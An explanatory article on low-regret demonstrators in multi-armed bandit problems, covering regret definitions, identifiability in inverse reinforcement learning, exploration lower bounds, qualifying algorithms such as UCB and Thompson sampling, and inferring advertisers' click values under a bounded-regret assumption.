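# Low-regret demonstrators: sublinear regret with high probability as a model of a competent agent that is still exploring

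## Inferring goals from an agent that is still learning

A low-regret demonstrator is an agent that learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward, and learns well enough that its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, approaches zero as it makes more choices. The term is used in research on inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. An observer sees which options the demonstrator picks, but not the rewards it receives, and tries to infer how much each option is worth to it.

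Inferring a demonstrator's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about how competent the demonstrator is. A diner's order reveals her favourite dish if she knows the whole menu and always orders what she likes best, but it reveals nothing about her tastes if she picks at random. Most diners are somewhere in between. They are new to the restaurant, try a few dishes, have some bad meals, and eventually settle on a choice. Low regret is one way to define this middle case precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

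In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) set the same situation in a casino. You watch a friend who has read the textbook on the subject play a row of slot machines. You can't see the payouts, and you don't know exactly which strategy your friend is using. Can you tell what your friend believes about the machines?

### Bandits, gaps and regret

The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The demonstrator chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, called arms. Each time it pulls an arm, it receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. The distributions don't change, but the demonstrator doesn't know them and learns about an arm only by pulling it. An assignment of reward distributions to arms is called an instance, and the number of rounds played is the horizon, T.

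Every arm i has a mean reward μ_i, and the best arm has the highest mean, μ*. The gap of arm i is the difference, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i: what the demonstrator gives up on average each time it pulls arm i when it could have pulled the best one. Regret adds these losses up. If n_i is the number of times the demonstrator has pulled arm i by the end, then

R_T = Σ_i Δ_i · n_i.

A demonstrator chooses between two arms with mean rewards 0.7 and 0.5, so the worse arm has a gap of 0.2. Over 1,000 rounds, it pulls the worse arm 100 times and the better arm 900 times. Always pulling the better arm would earn 700 on average, while the actual mix earns 900 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.5 = 680. The difference of 20 is the demonstrator's regret, which also equals the number of worse pulls times the gap, 100 × 0.2.

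Strictly speaking, this is the pseudo-regret, because it counts gaps between mean rewards and ignores luck. If each pull pays one coin or nothing, the demonstrator's actual winnings in this example will typically land about 15 coins above or below 680, a deviation nearly as large as the regret itself. Counting gaps removes that noise, so the measure reflects the demonstrator's choices. But neither the demonstrator nor the observer can compute it, because the demonstrator doesn't know the means and the observer knows even less. Regret is a measure for someone who knows the instance, usually the person proving the theorem.

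Regret never goes down, because later successes don't cancel earlier pulls of a bad arm, so the way to judge a learner is by how fast its regret grows. Suppose the demonstrator above plays on to 10,000 rounds. If it still pulls the worse arm a tenth of the time, its regret is 200 and its average loss is 0.02 per round, the same as before, so it has learned nothing. If it has pulled the worse arm only 300 times, its regret is 60 and its average loss has fallen to 0.006 per round. Regret is sublinear, written R_T = o(T), when the average loss per round falls towards zero as the horizon grows.

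*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses battery research as an example of a bandit problem. Each protocol for charging a battery is an arm, the battery's lifetime is the reward, and a bandit algorithm chooses which protocol the laboratory tries next. The record of which protocols it tried, and when, might show how good each one is without anyone rerunning the experiment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a service recommends films to a viewer who is still finding out what she likes. She watches a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers the most, so the service would misjudge her preferences if it treated each early choice as a considered one.

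### What an expert doesn't show

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the agent's actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the costs that a control system was minimising by watching it run optimally. In the 1970s, economists studied similar questions about how to infer people's utilities from their choices. The problem entered machine learning with a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* stated it in the form most people first encountered, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

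An optimal demonstrator's behaviour does not fully reveal the rewards. If the demonstrator knows the two arms above and always pulls the better one, the observer learns which arm is best but not by how much. The means could be 0.7 and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.69, or 0.7 and 0, and the behaviour would be the same. This is the identifiability problem, in which different rewards produce identical behaviour, so the observer cannot distinguish them even with more data.

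Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the point with a learner that plays the first action in every round. This is perfect play if the first action pays 1 and the others pay 0, if all the actions pay the same, or under any other rewards where no action pays more than the first. Whatever the observer guesses, one of these possibilities makes the guess wrong by a fixed amount in every round, so the accumulated error grows in proportion to the horizon. Under all of these rewards the learner has exactly zero regret, which makes it the most competent demonstrator possible, but it is also the least informative. If some other action paid more, always playing the first would perform very badly.

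A constant reward makes every way of behaving optimal, so it fits whatever the observer sees. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule this reward out, and that an observer can just as easily make the opposite error, because an agent that is indifferent to the outcome may happen to act exactly like one that isn't. Guo and colleagues exclude the constant reward by assuming that there is a single best arm. They also set aside a milder ambiguity. Adding the same amount to every arm's mean wouldn't change how a sensible demonstrator behaves, so the observer can hope to learn the gaps between the means but not their overall level, unless someone supplies the best arm's mean.

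Knowing which arm the agent prefers is enough to copy it while the environment stays the same, but predicting its behaviour after a change also requires the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. Suppose a penalty of 0.1 is now subtracted from the reward for each pull of the better arm. The demonstrator should stay with that arm if the original means were 0.7 and 0.5, but switch if they were 0.7 and 0.65. An observer who knows only which arm it preferred can't tell which it will do. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will be misleading under the new policy.

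A common solution is to assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes them more often when they lose less reward. In the usual version, it picks each arm with a probability proportional to exp(μ_i/λ), where λ is the noise level. With λ = 0.1 and the two arms above, it pulls the worse one about 12 per cent of the time. An observer who knows λ can infer the gap of 0.2 from these frequencies. For a single repeated choice, the analysis by Cao and colleagues implies that the observer can recover the values of μ_i except for their overall level.

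This model works, but it assumes that the demonstrator never improves. The demonstrator pulls the worse arm 12 per cent of the time, however many rounds it has played, so its regret grows linearly, from about 24 after 1,000 rounds to about 240 after 10,000. That may be a fair description of someone who is careless or distracted, but it is a poor one of someone who is learning, because a learner's mistakes become less frequent over time.

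### During learning rather than after

In a 1998 paper quoted by Guo and colleagues, Russell asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Much of the later work instead assumed that the demonstrator was optimal or close to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that even research on uncertain or error-prone people has mostly treated their behaviour as fixed over time.

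The learning phase reveals more because a learner has to find out that an option is bad before it can drop it, and how long that takes depends on how bad the option is. With the earlier arms that pay one coin or nothing, distinguishing a mean of 0.7 from a mean of 0.5 takes about 45 pulls of each arm, if the gap must be twice the typical error in comparing the two averages. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.68 takes about 4,300. A gap ten times smaller needs roughly a hundred times as many pulls because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

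If a demonstrator tries an arm fifty times and never returns to it, that arm's average reward is probably far below the best arm's, whereas if it is still going back after several thousand pulls, the difference is probably small. The observer sees none of the rewards, but the demonstrator acts on the rewards it sees, so the timing of its choices gives some information about them. Guo and colleagues claim that an observer can therefore learn how far apart the arms are, as well as how they rank, which can be learned by counting pulls.

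This inference can fail for two reasons. The observer may not know how patient the demonstrator is, and fifty pulls by a hasty agent are weaker evidence than fifty by a careful one. The demonstrator may also not be responding to its rewards. For example, if it stops exploring at a time fixed in advance, that time carries no information about the arms. The observer also learns about a bad arm from the demonstrator's pulls of it, and those pulls add to regret, so a demonstrator with lower regret tends to reveal less about the bad arms.

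To talk about learners in general, without describing each one, Guo and colleagues needed a minimum standard of competence. Their paper first circulated in 2021, and Guo and colleagues published it the following year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. A low-regret demonstrator, in their words, is one whose regret "scales sublinearly in T with high probability", by which they mean that R_T = o(T) with a probability that goes to 1 as T goes to infinity. In plainer terms, pick any small loss per round, say a hundredth of a coin. Over a long enough horizon, the chance that the demonstrator loses more than that per round becomes as small as you like. (They write out the formula for regret only as an expected value; the natural reading of R_T in the definition is the gap count given above, for a single run.)

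Similar definitions appear in the literature under inconsistent names. Petriconi and colleagues call an algorithm "no-regret" if its expected regret is sublinear, which constrains the average over runs rather than the regret in most runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in their simplest setting, require a sublinear bound that holds with no probability attached. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), which studies a principal who pays a learning agent, comes closest to the wording of Guo and colleagues but specifies rates for both the regret bound and the probability that it holds. It requires the agent's regret to stay below C·T^κ, for some constant C and some κ less than 1, with probability at least 1 − T^(−ζ) for some positive ζ. This rules out learners whose regret is barely sublinear and limits how slowly the chance of failure may shrink.

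All of these versions describe the demonstrator's results and leave its method open. A demonstrator qualifies if its losses taper off fast enough, whether it computes confidence intervals, follows a hunch or already knows the answer. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls no-regret "in a sense a lower bound on rationality", since an agent that always makes the rational choice also meets the condition. This breadth makes the assumption attractive, but researchers disagree about it because an observer may not learn much about any one agent from an assumption that admits so many kinds.

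Researchers disagree about whether a bound on regret is enough to infer a learning agent's goals. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos treat it as enough in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), where they infer what bidders in repeated auctions are willing to pay by assuming that their regret is small, whatever algorithm they use. Guo and colleagues hold that the observer must also know the algorithm, because the behavior of some low-regret demonstrators reveals nothing about the size of the gaps between the arms' rewards. Others model the learner's internal state. Petriconi and colleagues model its current beliefs about the arms, while *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) models the successive updates to its policy.

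## What the definition requires and which algorithms meet it

The definition that Guo and colleagues give combines two kinds of statement. "R_T = o(T)" describes how a sequence behaves as T grows, but R_T is a random number, and two runs of the same demonstrator on the same instance will usually end with different amounts of regret. To make sense of the combination, fix a benchmark f(T) that grows more slowly than T, and require the chance that R_T ≤ f(T) to tend to 1. This is equivalent to the plain-language version given earlier, that for every ε > 0

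P(R_T/T > ε) → 0 as T → ∞.

This is convergence of R_T/T to zero in probability. If a benchmark f exists, f(T)/T eventually stays below ε, so any run within the benchmark then loses less than ε per round on average. Conversely, if the chance of an average loss above ε vanishes for every ε, you can build a benchmark by lowering ε in steps, waiting before each step until the chance of exceeding the new ε is small.

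### Most runs and the average run

In the limit, the definition is equivalent to Petriconi and colleagues' requirement of sublinear expected regret. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a run can lose at most 1 per round, and rare bad runs therefore add little to the average regret per round.

Suppose first that expected regret is sublinear. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds some level is at most its mean divided by that level, so

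P(R_T/T > ε) ≤ E[R_T]/(εT),

and the right-hand side tends to zero. If expected regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, for instance, at most one run in ten can lose more than 0.1 per round. For the other direction, write Δ_max for the largest gap and separate the runs that lose at most ε per round from those that lose more:

E[R_T]/T ≤ ε + Δ_max · P(R_T/T > ε).

The last term goes to zero as T grows, and ε can be as small as you like, so the expected loss per round also goes to zero. This is a simple case of the bounded convergence theorem. Without the cap, the argument would fail because losses could grow as the runs that incur them become rarer.

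The high-probability and expected-regret forms of the definition agree on whether regret is sublinear, but they can give very different growth rates. For example, a demonstrator might have a regret of ln T in most runs but play the worse of two arms throughout with probability T^(−1/2). If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.2 and there are a million rounds, 999 runs in 1,000 end with a regret of about 14, and the remaining one ends with 200,000. The expected regret is about 214, nearly all of it from the one bad run. As the horizon grows, typical regret grows like ln T and expected regret like √T. Both are sublinear, so the demonstrator qualifies under either form.

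A stricter condition requires the average loss over a single endless run to tend to zero with probability one, or "almost surely". Any demonstrator that meets this condition also meets the definition, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a good learner might sometimes relapse, playing a bad arm throughout rounds 2^k to 2^(k+1) with probability 1/k, independently of what it did before. A recent relapse is unlikely at any one distant horizon, so this learner is a low-regret demonstrator. But the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the relapses never stop, with probability one. Each relapse brings the average loss since the first round back up to at least half the bad arm's gap.

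Some algorithms take the horizon T as an input and play differently when T is 1,000 than when it is 10,000, so they have no single infinite run. The two algorithms that Guo and colleagues analyse are of this kind, so a statement about the probability of low regret at each horizon suits them better than an almost-sure statement about an infinite run.

It matters less whether one counts gaps or the rewards that the demonstrator actually collects. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) starts from the rewards, then studies the expected value, in which luck cancels out. In a single run, luck adds noise of order √T, about 460 coins in a million rounds for an arm that pays a coin 70 per cent of the time. Divided by T, this noise goes to zero as T grows, so the same demonstrators qualify under both measures. The regret proof by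 Guo and colleagues bounds the gap count, though one line treats the two quantities as equal when they are equal only on average.

### Every instance of a class

Sublinear regret has to hold on every instance of some class, here all assignments of distributions on [0, 1] that have a single best arm. Otherwise, the learner described earlier that always plays the first action would count as perfectly competent wherever that action is best. Guo and colleagues leave this requirement implicit in their definition, but they rely on it when they say an algorithm has low regret "for all bandit instances". *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016), a study of how small regret can be, excludes "always pull arm 1" for the same reason.

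The order of the conditions matters too, because the definition fixes an instance and then lets the horizon grow. If you fix the horizon first, you can always find a hard instance. Garivier and colleagues re-derive a classical result that for any strategy on K arms and any horizon T of at least K, some instance gives an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20. No demonstrator can therefore keep its regret logarithmic with the same constant on all instances. The closer together the arms' mean rewards are, the longer the horizon must be before the guarantee is informative.

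This makes the assumption harder to check, because an observer sees the demonstrator on only one instance, while the low-regret condition also covers what it would have done on others. A demonstrator that plays arm 1 in every round may know that arm 1 is best or may never have considered the other arms, and the record of pulls is the same in both cases.

### Why low regret forces exploration

A demonstrator that must do well on every instance has to keep sampling the arms that look bad. The standard proof compares the original instance with one whose arms have been changed enough that the algorithm would have to behave completely differently, then works out how much evidence the algorithm needs to tell the two apart. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) credits Lai and Robbins (1985) with popularising this method.

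Suppose two arms each pay one coin or nothing, with means of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. In an altered instance, arm 2 has a mean of 0.8 and arm 1 is unchanged. Low regret requires the demonstrator to pull arm 2 rarely on the original instance and almost always on the altered one. Arm 1 pays the same way on both, so the demonstrator can tell them apart only by pulling arm 2.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much one reward helps to tell them apart. It is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that a reward from one distribution gives against the other. For arms that pay one coin or nothing, with means p and q, it is

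kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is 0.22 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a general inequality that limits how differently an algorithm can behave on two instances, given how much evidence it collects. Garivier and colleagues extended it from the probability of an event to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. Apply their version to the fraction of rounds spent on arm 2, with E for averages on the original instance and E′ for averages on the altered one:

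E[n_2] · KL ≥ kl(E[n_2]/T, E′[n_2]/T).

The left-hand side is the expected evidence from all pulls of arm 2, and the right-hand side measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour changes between the instances. Garivier and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to obtain

E[n_2] · KL ≥ (1 − E[n_2]/T) · ln(T/(T − E′[n_2])) − ln 2.

T − E′[n_2] is the expected number of pulls of arm 1 on the altered instance, where arm 1 is the worse arm. If regret is sublinear there, these pulls are a vanishing fraction of T, so the logarithm grows without limit. If regret is also sublinear on the original instance, the factor in front of the logarithm tends to 1. The expected number of pulls of arm 2 on the original instance must therefore grow without limit, even though arm 2 is the worse arm there. Sublinear regret alone is enough for this result. Garivier and colleagues assume more when they use this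 inequality because they want a rate of growth.

Suppose the horizon is 10,000. If the demonstrator would pull the wrong arm 100 times on the altered instance, it must pull arm 2 at least 17 times on average on the original one. If it would pull the wrong arm only 10 times, the minimum rises to 27. The fewer mistakes the demonstrator would make on the altered instance, which it doesn't face, the more it must check arm 2 on the original one.

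A similar argument works for individual runs. A pull of arm 2 that pays nothing is 2.5 times as likely on the original instance as on the altered one (0.5 against 0.2), and a pull that pays a coin is less likely. The chance of pulling arm 2 at most m times on the original instance is therefore at most 2.5^m times the chance on the altered one. A low-regret demonstrator pulls arm 2 almost all the time on the altered instance, so for any fixed m, the chance there tends to zero as the run gets longer. Nearly every sufficiently long run on the original instance therefore contains more than m pulls of arm 2, which is the worse arm there.

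The argument assumes that the demonstrator knows nothing about the instance except what its rewards reveal. An agent told which arm is best can have zero regret on every instance without exploring. The argument also assumes that the class of instances contains the altered one. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) describes a strategy whose regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays, provided the agent knows the best arm's mean and a lower bound on the smallest gap. If the agent knows that the best mean is 0.7, it can rule out any instance with an arm at 0.8. For arm 2 to be best, it would need a mean of 0.7 and arm 1 would need a lower one. The agent would notice that arm 1's mean was lower because it already plays arm 1 all the time. Guo and colleagues give the best mean to the observer, not to the demonstrator, so their demonstrators still have to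 explore.

How much exploration the argument forces depends on how low the regret is. Lai and Robbins considered algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every instance. For these, T − E′[n_2] is eventually below T^a for any a > 0, so the logarithm is at least (1 − a) ln T. Letting a shrink to zero, and placing the altered arm only just above the best one, gives the Lai–Robbins bound. For arms that pay one coin or nothing, it states that in the long run

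E[n_i] ≥ ln T / kl(μ_i, μ*), approximately.

For arms with means of 0.5 and 0.7, kl is 0.087, so the worse arm needs about 11.5 ln T pulls. That is 106 pulls in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 21, and 158 pulls in a million rounds, for a regret of 32.

The bare definition of a low-regret demonstrator doesn't guarantee this much exploration. Salomon and colleagues show that if regret may grow as fast as T^α, the bound is multiplied by 1 − α, and that if regret need only be o(T), no logarithmic bound holds. For example, if a demonstrator would play the wrong arm in a fraction 1/ln T of the rounds on the altered instance, the inequality guarantees only about eight pulls of arm 2 in a million rounds and ten in a billion. The guaranteed number grows without limit, but so slowly that an observer might wait a very long time for useful evidence about the bad arm.

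### Algorithms that qualify

Explore-then-commit is the simplest qualifying algorithm. In the version that Guo and colleagues describe, the demonstrator pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then plays the arm with the highest average for the rest of the horizon. With a million rounds, it explores for 10,000. The exponent balances two sources of regret. Exploring for N rounds adds at most N. It also leaves an error of roughly 1/√N in the averages, so the demonstrator may commit to an arm that is worse by about that much, which adds regret of up to T/√N. The two amounts are equal when N = T^(2/3), so regret is of that order. The length of the exploration phase doesn't depend on the rewards, which matters when an observer tries to infer their size.

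In successive arm elimination (SAE), when exploration ends depends on the rewards. The demonstrator pulls every surviving arm once per pass and tracks each arm's average reward. After each pass, it drops any arm whose average is at least two margins below the highest. The margin is √(2L/n), where n is the number of completed passes and L is a setting that controls caution, usually ln T. When one arm is left, the demonstrator plays it until the end. With two arms whose means are 0.7 and 0.5 and a horizon of T = 10,000, two margins shrink to 0.2, the gap between the means, after about 1,840 passes. The demonstrator will typically drop the worse arm around then, with a regret of about 370.

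Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms never permanently drop an arm. In each round the demonstrator adds a margin to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. In UCB1, the best-known version, the margin after t rounds is √(2 ln t / n_i), where n_i is the number of times arm i has been pulled. For example, if after 460 rounds one arm has an average of 0.72 from 400 pulls and the other has an average of 0.48 from 60, the margins are about 0.18 and 0.45. The totals are then 0.90 and 0.93, so the demonstrator plays the arm with the lower average. This reduces that arm's margin, and the demonstrator soon returns to the other arm. The margin of an unplayed arm rises slowly because ln t keeps growing, so the demonstrator always plays it again eventually.

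Salomon and colleagues quote a bound of 12 ln T/Δ_i² on the expected pulls of a bad arm under UCB1. For a gap of 0.2 this is 300 ln T, which is well above the Lai–Robbins bound of 11.5 ln T but grows at the same rate. They also show that if the 2 in the margin is replaced with a number ρ below 1/2, expected regret on hard instances grows roughly like T^(1−2ρ), so with ρ = 1/4 it grows roughly like √T. In their proof, the excess comes from rare runs in which the best arm gives low rewards at first and the margin is too small to bring the demonstrator back to it. The algorithm still has sublinear regret for any positive ρ, even one so small that it explores very little.

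Guo and colleagues analyse SAE and UCB with an adjustable margin. They set

L = (T^α − 1)/α, with 0 ≤ α < 1,

and use the margin √(2L/n_i) in both algorithms. A higher α makes the margins wider and the demonstrator slower to give up on an arm. At α = 0 the formula is undefined, but since T^α is approximately 1 + α ln T for small α, L tends to ln T, which is the usual choice. Their Proposition 1 states that for any horizon longer than the number of arms,

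R_T ≤ Σ 32(T^α − 1)/(αΔ_i) with probability at least 1 − 4K/T³,

where the sum runs over all arms except the best. (A remark elsewhere in the paper has Δ_i² in the denominator for the logarithmic case. That is the right order for the number of pulls; multiplying by the gap to get regret leaves Δ_i.)

The proof uses the fact that, with the stated probability, every average stays within one margin of its true mean throughout the run. A bad arm's margin shrinks to a quarter of its gap after 32L/Δ_i² pulls. Under SAE, the averages of the bad arm and the best arm are then each within Δ_i/4 of their means, so they differ by at least Δ_i/2, which is two margins, and the demonstrator drops the bad arm. It never drops the best arm, whose average never falls two margins behind another arm's. Under UCB, the bad arm's average plus its margin is then at most μ_i + Δ_i/2, while the best arm's average plus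 its margin is at least μ*, so the demonstrator doesn't return to the bad arm. Multiplying the number of pulls by the gap gives the bound.

For two arms with a gap of 0.2, the bound has the following values. Each percentage is relative to the regret from playing the worse arm in every round.

| α | Bound after a million rounds | Bound after a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (logarithmic) | 2,210 (1.1%) | 3,316 (0.002%) |
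| 0.25 | 19,600 (9.8%) | 113,000 (0.06%) |
| 0.5 | 320,000 (over 100%) | 10.1 million (5.1%) |

At α = 0.5, the bound for a million rounds is larger than any run's possible regret, so it is useless, but the algorithm is still a low-regret demonstrator. The bound is also loose. In the SAE example above, with α = 0 and 10,000 rounds, it is 1,474, about four times the typical regret. Its failure probability is only 8 in a trillion for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Even if every failed run had the largest possible regret, these runs would add at most 4K/T² to expected regret. So for these algorithms, nearly the same bound holds for expected regret.

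Thompson sampling is the oldest of these methods, proposed by William Thompson in 1933 for medical trials. Instead of using margins, the demonstrator keeps a probability distribution for the mean of each arm. In each round it draws a value from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates the distribution for that arm. Suppose it starts out treating all possible means as equally likely, and one arm has since paid out on 7 of 10 pulls and another on 2 of 4. The second arm has a lower average but also a less certain one, and its draw is the higher of the two about 24 per cent of the time. This equals the probability, given the demonstrator's beliefs, that the second arm is better. As evidence accumulates, this probability falls towards zero and the demonstrator explores less. Kaufmann and colleagues list Thompson sampling among the algorithms whose regret matches the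 Lai–Robbins bound, along with KL-UCB, a version of UCB that computes its margins from the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In ε-greedy play, the demonstrator picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. The general requirement for low regret is that ε tends to zero while its sum over all rounds is infinite. If ε is 1/√t in round t, for example, a million rounds include about 2,000 random choices. With two arms and a gap of 0.2, half of these go to the worse arm and add about 200 to the regret. Random choices continue forever, so every average converges to its true mean and the greedy choices eventually settle on the best arm. If ε is 1/t² instead, the expected number of random choices over an endless run is less than two, and the demonstrator may never correct a bad start.

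### Habits that fail

Pure greedy play is ε-greedy with no random choices. The demonstrator tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the highest average. With means of 0.7 and 0.5, there is a 15 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better arm pays nothing on its first pull and the worse arm pays a coin. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the demonstrator plays the worse arm forever. That possibility alone adds an average of 0.03 to regret in every later round, so regret is linear.

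Greedy play fails because the demonstrator sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Hartline notes that the same rule, called "follow the leader", is optimal when rewards come from fixed distributions and the agent sees the reward every option would have given. For example, an investor can look up the returns on shares she didn't buy, so she could achieve low regret without exploring.

Some algorithms fail the definition even though they find the best arm. If ε-greedy keeps ε fixed at 0.1, it explores forever and its estimates of the average rewards become arbitrarily accurate, but with two arms it still plays the worse one in 5 per cent of rounds. Its regret therefore grows linearly, by an average of 0.01 per round if the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.2. Softmax, the noisy choice rule described earlier, fails for the same reason when its noise level is fixed.

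A small change to softmax fixes this, at least when the agent sees every option's payoff. Hartline describes exponential weights, a rule in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its total past payoff. Fixed-noise softmax uses average payoffs, and the difference between them settles at 0.2. With exponential weights, the difference between the totals grows by 0.2 per round, so the better action's probability approaches 1. Suppose there are k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. If the agent sets its learning rate to √(ln k/n), Hartline shows that its expected regret per round, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, is at most 2√(ln k/n). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.017. It holds even if an adversary chooses the payoffs.

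Choosing arms in proportion to their mean payoffs also fails the definition. With means of 0.7 and 0.3, the demonstrator plays the better arm 70 per cent of the time and the worse arm 30 per cent. Each play of the worse arm loses 0.4 in expected payoff, so the demonstrator loses 0.12 per round on average, or 120,000 over a million rounds, however well it knows the means. People's choices in experiments sometimes look like this, which is one reason to ask whether the low-regret assumption suits them.

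This habit is usually called probability matching. Thompson sampling is also called that, but it matches a different probability. Someone who chooses in proportion to payoffs matches each arm's probability of reward, which stays at 0.7 for one arm and 0.3 for the other. A demonstrator that uses Thompson sampling matches the probability that each arm is best. After enough pulls, it is nearly certain that the arm with a mean of 0.7 is best, so it plays that arm nearly all the time. The two can look alike over a short record, but only Thompson sampling has sublinear regret.

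### Why use such a weak condition

A demonstrator new to a bandit problem can't be optimal on every instance, because whichever arm it pulls first is the wrong one on some instance. Low regret is about the weakest requirement for a competent agent that is still learning. It allows early mistakes of any kind, as long as mistakes become a vanishing fraction of all pulls. An inference that needed only low regret would hold whether the demonstrator used UCB, Thompson sampling or any other low-regret rule.

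If the demonstrator depends on its own rewards, the assumption also guarantees that it pulls inferior arms, which an optimal demonstrator would not do. Guo and colleagues want to use those pulls when the observer has only a single record. They contrast this with earlier work on improving demonstrators, which needs many demonstrations to estimate population averages. A claim about nearly every run is more useful to an observer with one record than a claim about the average over runs. This is a reason to state the definition in terms of probability, even though the expected version is equivalent in the limit.

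But the definition doesn't specify how quickly regret per round must fall or how quickly pulls of a bad arm must accumulate. The observer knows that evidence about every arm will keep arriving, but not how much to expect by, say, round 10,000. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the gaps using the specific margins of SAE and UCB, together with the bound in Proposition 1, rather than the definition alone.

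## The view that a regret bound alone is enough for inference

An observer rarely knows which learning rule an agent uses. Companies keep their bidding software secret, most people couldn't write down the rule they follow, and either may change methods partway through. An inference that needed only a bound on regret would still work in all these cases.

Economists who infer what bidders are willing to pay have usually assumed that the auction has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which every bidder's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. Hartline argues that this assumption is too strong. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, so people can't be expected to either. Low regret is much easier to achieve, because each agent can reach it alone with a simple algorithm, without predicting what the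 others will do. Fully rational bidders also have low regret, so the observer doesn't need to know whether a bidder is still learning.

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* adds that assuming small regret avoids two practical problems with equilibrium methods. First, a game can have several equilibria, so the observer has to guess which one the bidders are in. Second, in markets that change over time, equilibrium methods require bidders to hold correct beliefs about their rivals. This is implausible in online advertising, where campaigns start and stop daily and the platform keeps running experiments.

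### The best fixed choice in hindsight

Regret needs a different benchmark here, because a bid has no fixed mean reward: what it earns depends on what the other bidders do. The usual benchmark is instead the best fixed action in hindsight, the single action that would have earned the most if the agent had taken it in every round. If u_t(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and a_t is the action the agent took, then

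regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t).

When rewards come from fixed distributions, a demonstrator has sublinear regret under this measure exactly when it does under the gap count. When conditions change, the fixed benchmark can be easy to beat. Suppose a high bid earns one coin each weekday and nothing at weekends, and a low bid does the reverse. Over 52 weeks, the best fixed bid earns 260 coins, while an advertiser who switches at the right times earns 364 and has a regret of −104. An agent with zero regret may therefore earn much less than it could.

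### Half-planes and the rationalizable set

The method in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* infers how much a click is worth to an advertiser in a search engine's auctions. The observer has a record of everyone's bids and knows the auction rules, so it can work out how many clicks the advertiser would have got with any other fixed bid, and at what price. It doesn't know the value of a click, v, or the advertiser's average regret, r, so it looks for the pairs of v and r that fit the record.

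In the following example, the advertiser varied its bids and bought 50 clicks a day for $40, on average. The observer considers three alternatives.

| Bids | Clicks per day | Cost per day | Condition on v and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 50 | $40 | |
| Always low | 30 | $17 | r ≥ 23 − 20v |
| Always medium | 60 | $47 | r ≥ 10v − 7 |
| Always high | 80 | $80 | r ≥ 30v − 40 |

The actual bids earned 50v − 40 a day, and always bidding low would have earned 30v − 17. The advertiser's regret r must be at least the difference, 23 − 20v. On a graph of r against v, the points that satisfy this condition are those on or above a straight line, which form a half-plane. Each alternative bid gives another half-plane, and the rationalizable set is the region where they all overlap. This region is convex because any intersection of half-planes is convex.

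The lowest point of the set is at v = $1 and r = $3, so if the advertiser's regret was below $3 a day, no value of a click is consistent with its bids. A looser assumption about competence gives a wider range of possible goals. If the advertiser's regret was at most $5 a day, a click is worth between $0.90 and $1.20 to it, and if it was at most $12, between $0.55 and $1.73.

For a single estimate, Hartline suggests the value with the smallest regret, here $1. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* instead uses the value with the smallest percentage regret, because losses in dollars are hard to compare between large and small campaigns. If a click is worth $1, the advertiser earned $10 when a fixed bid would have earned $13, a loss of 23 per cent. If a click is worth $1.65, it earned $42.50 when a fixed bid would have earned $52, a loss of 18 per cent, the smallest possible. The second method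 therefore gives an estimate 65 per cent higher from the same bids. If the model is right, the true pair is in the set, but it need not be at either of these points.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption slows estimation only slightly. With N sampled auctions, and under mild smoothness conditions, the error in locating the set shrinks roughly like (ln N/N)^(1/3), compared with N^(−1/3) for estimating values under equilibrium. For a million auctions, the extra factor is about 2.4. Sampling more auctions makes the estimate of the set's edges more precise but does not narrow the set itself.

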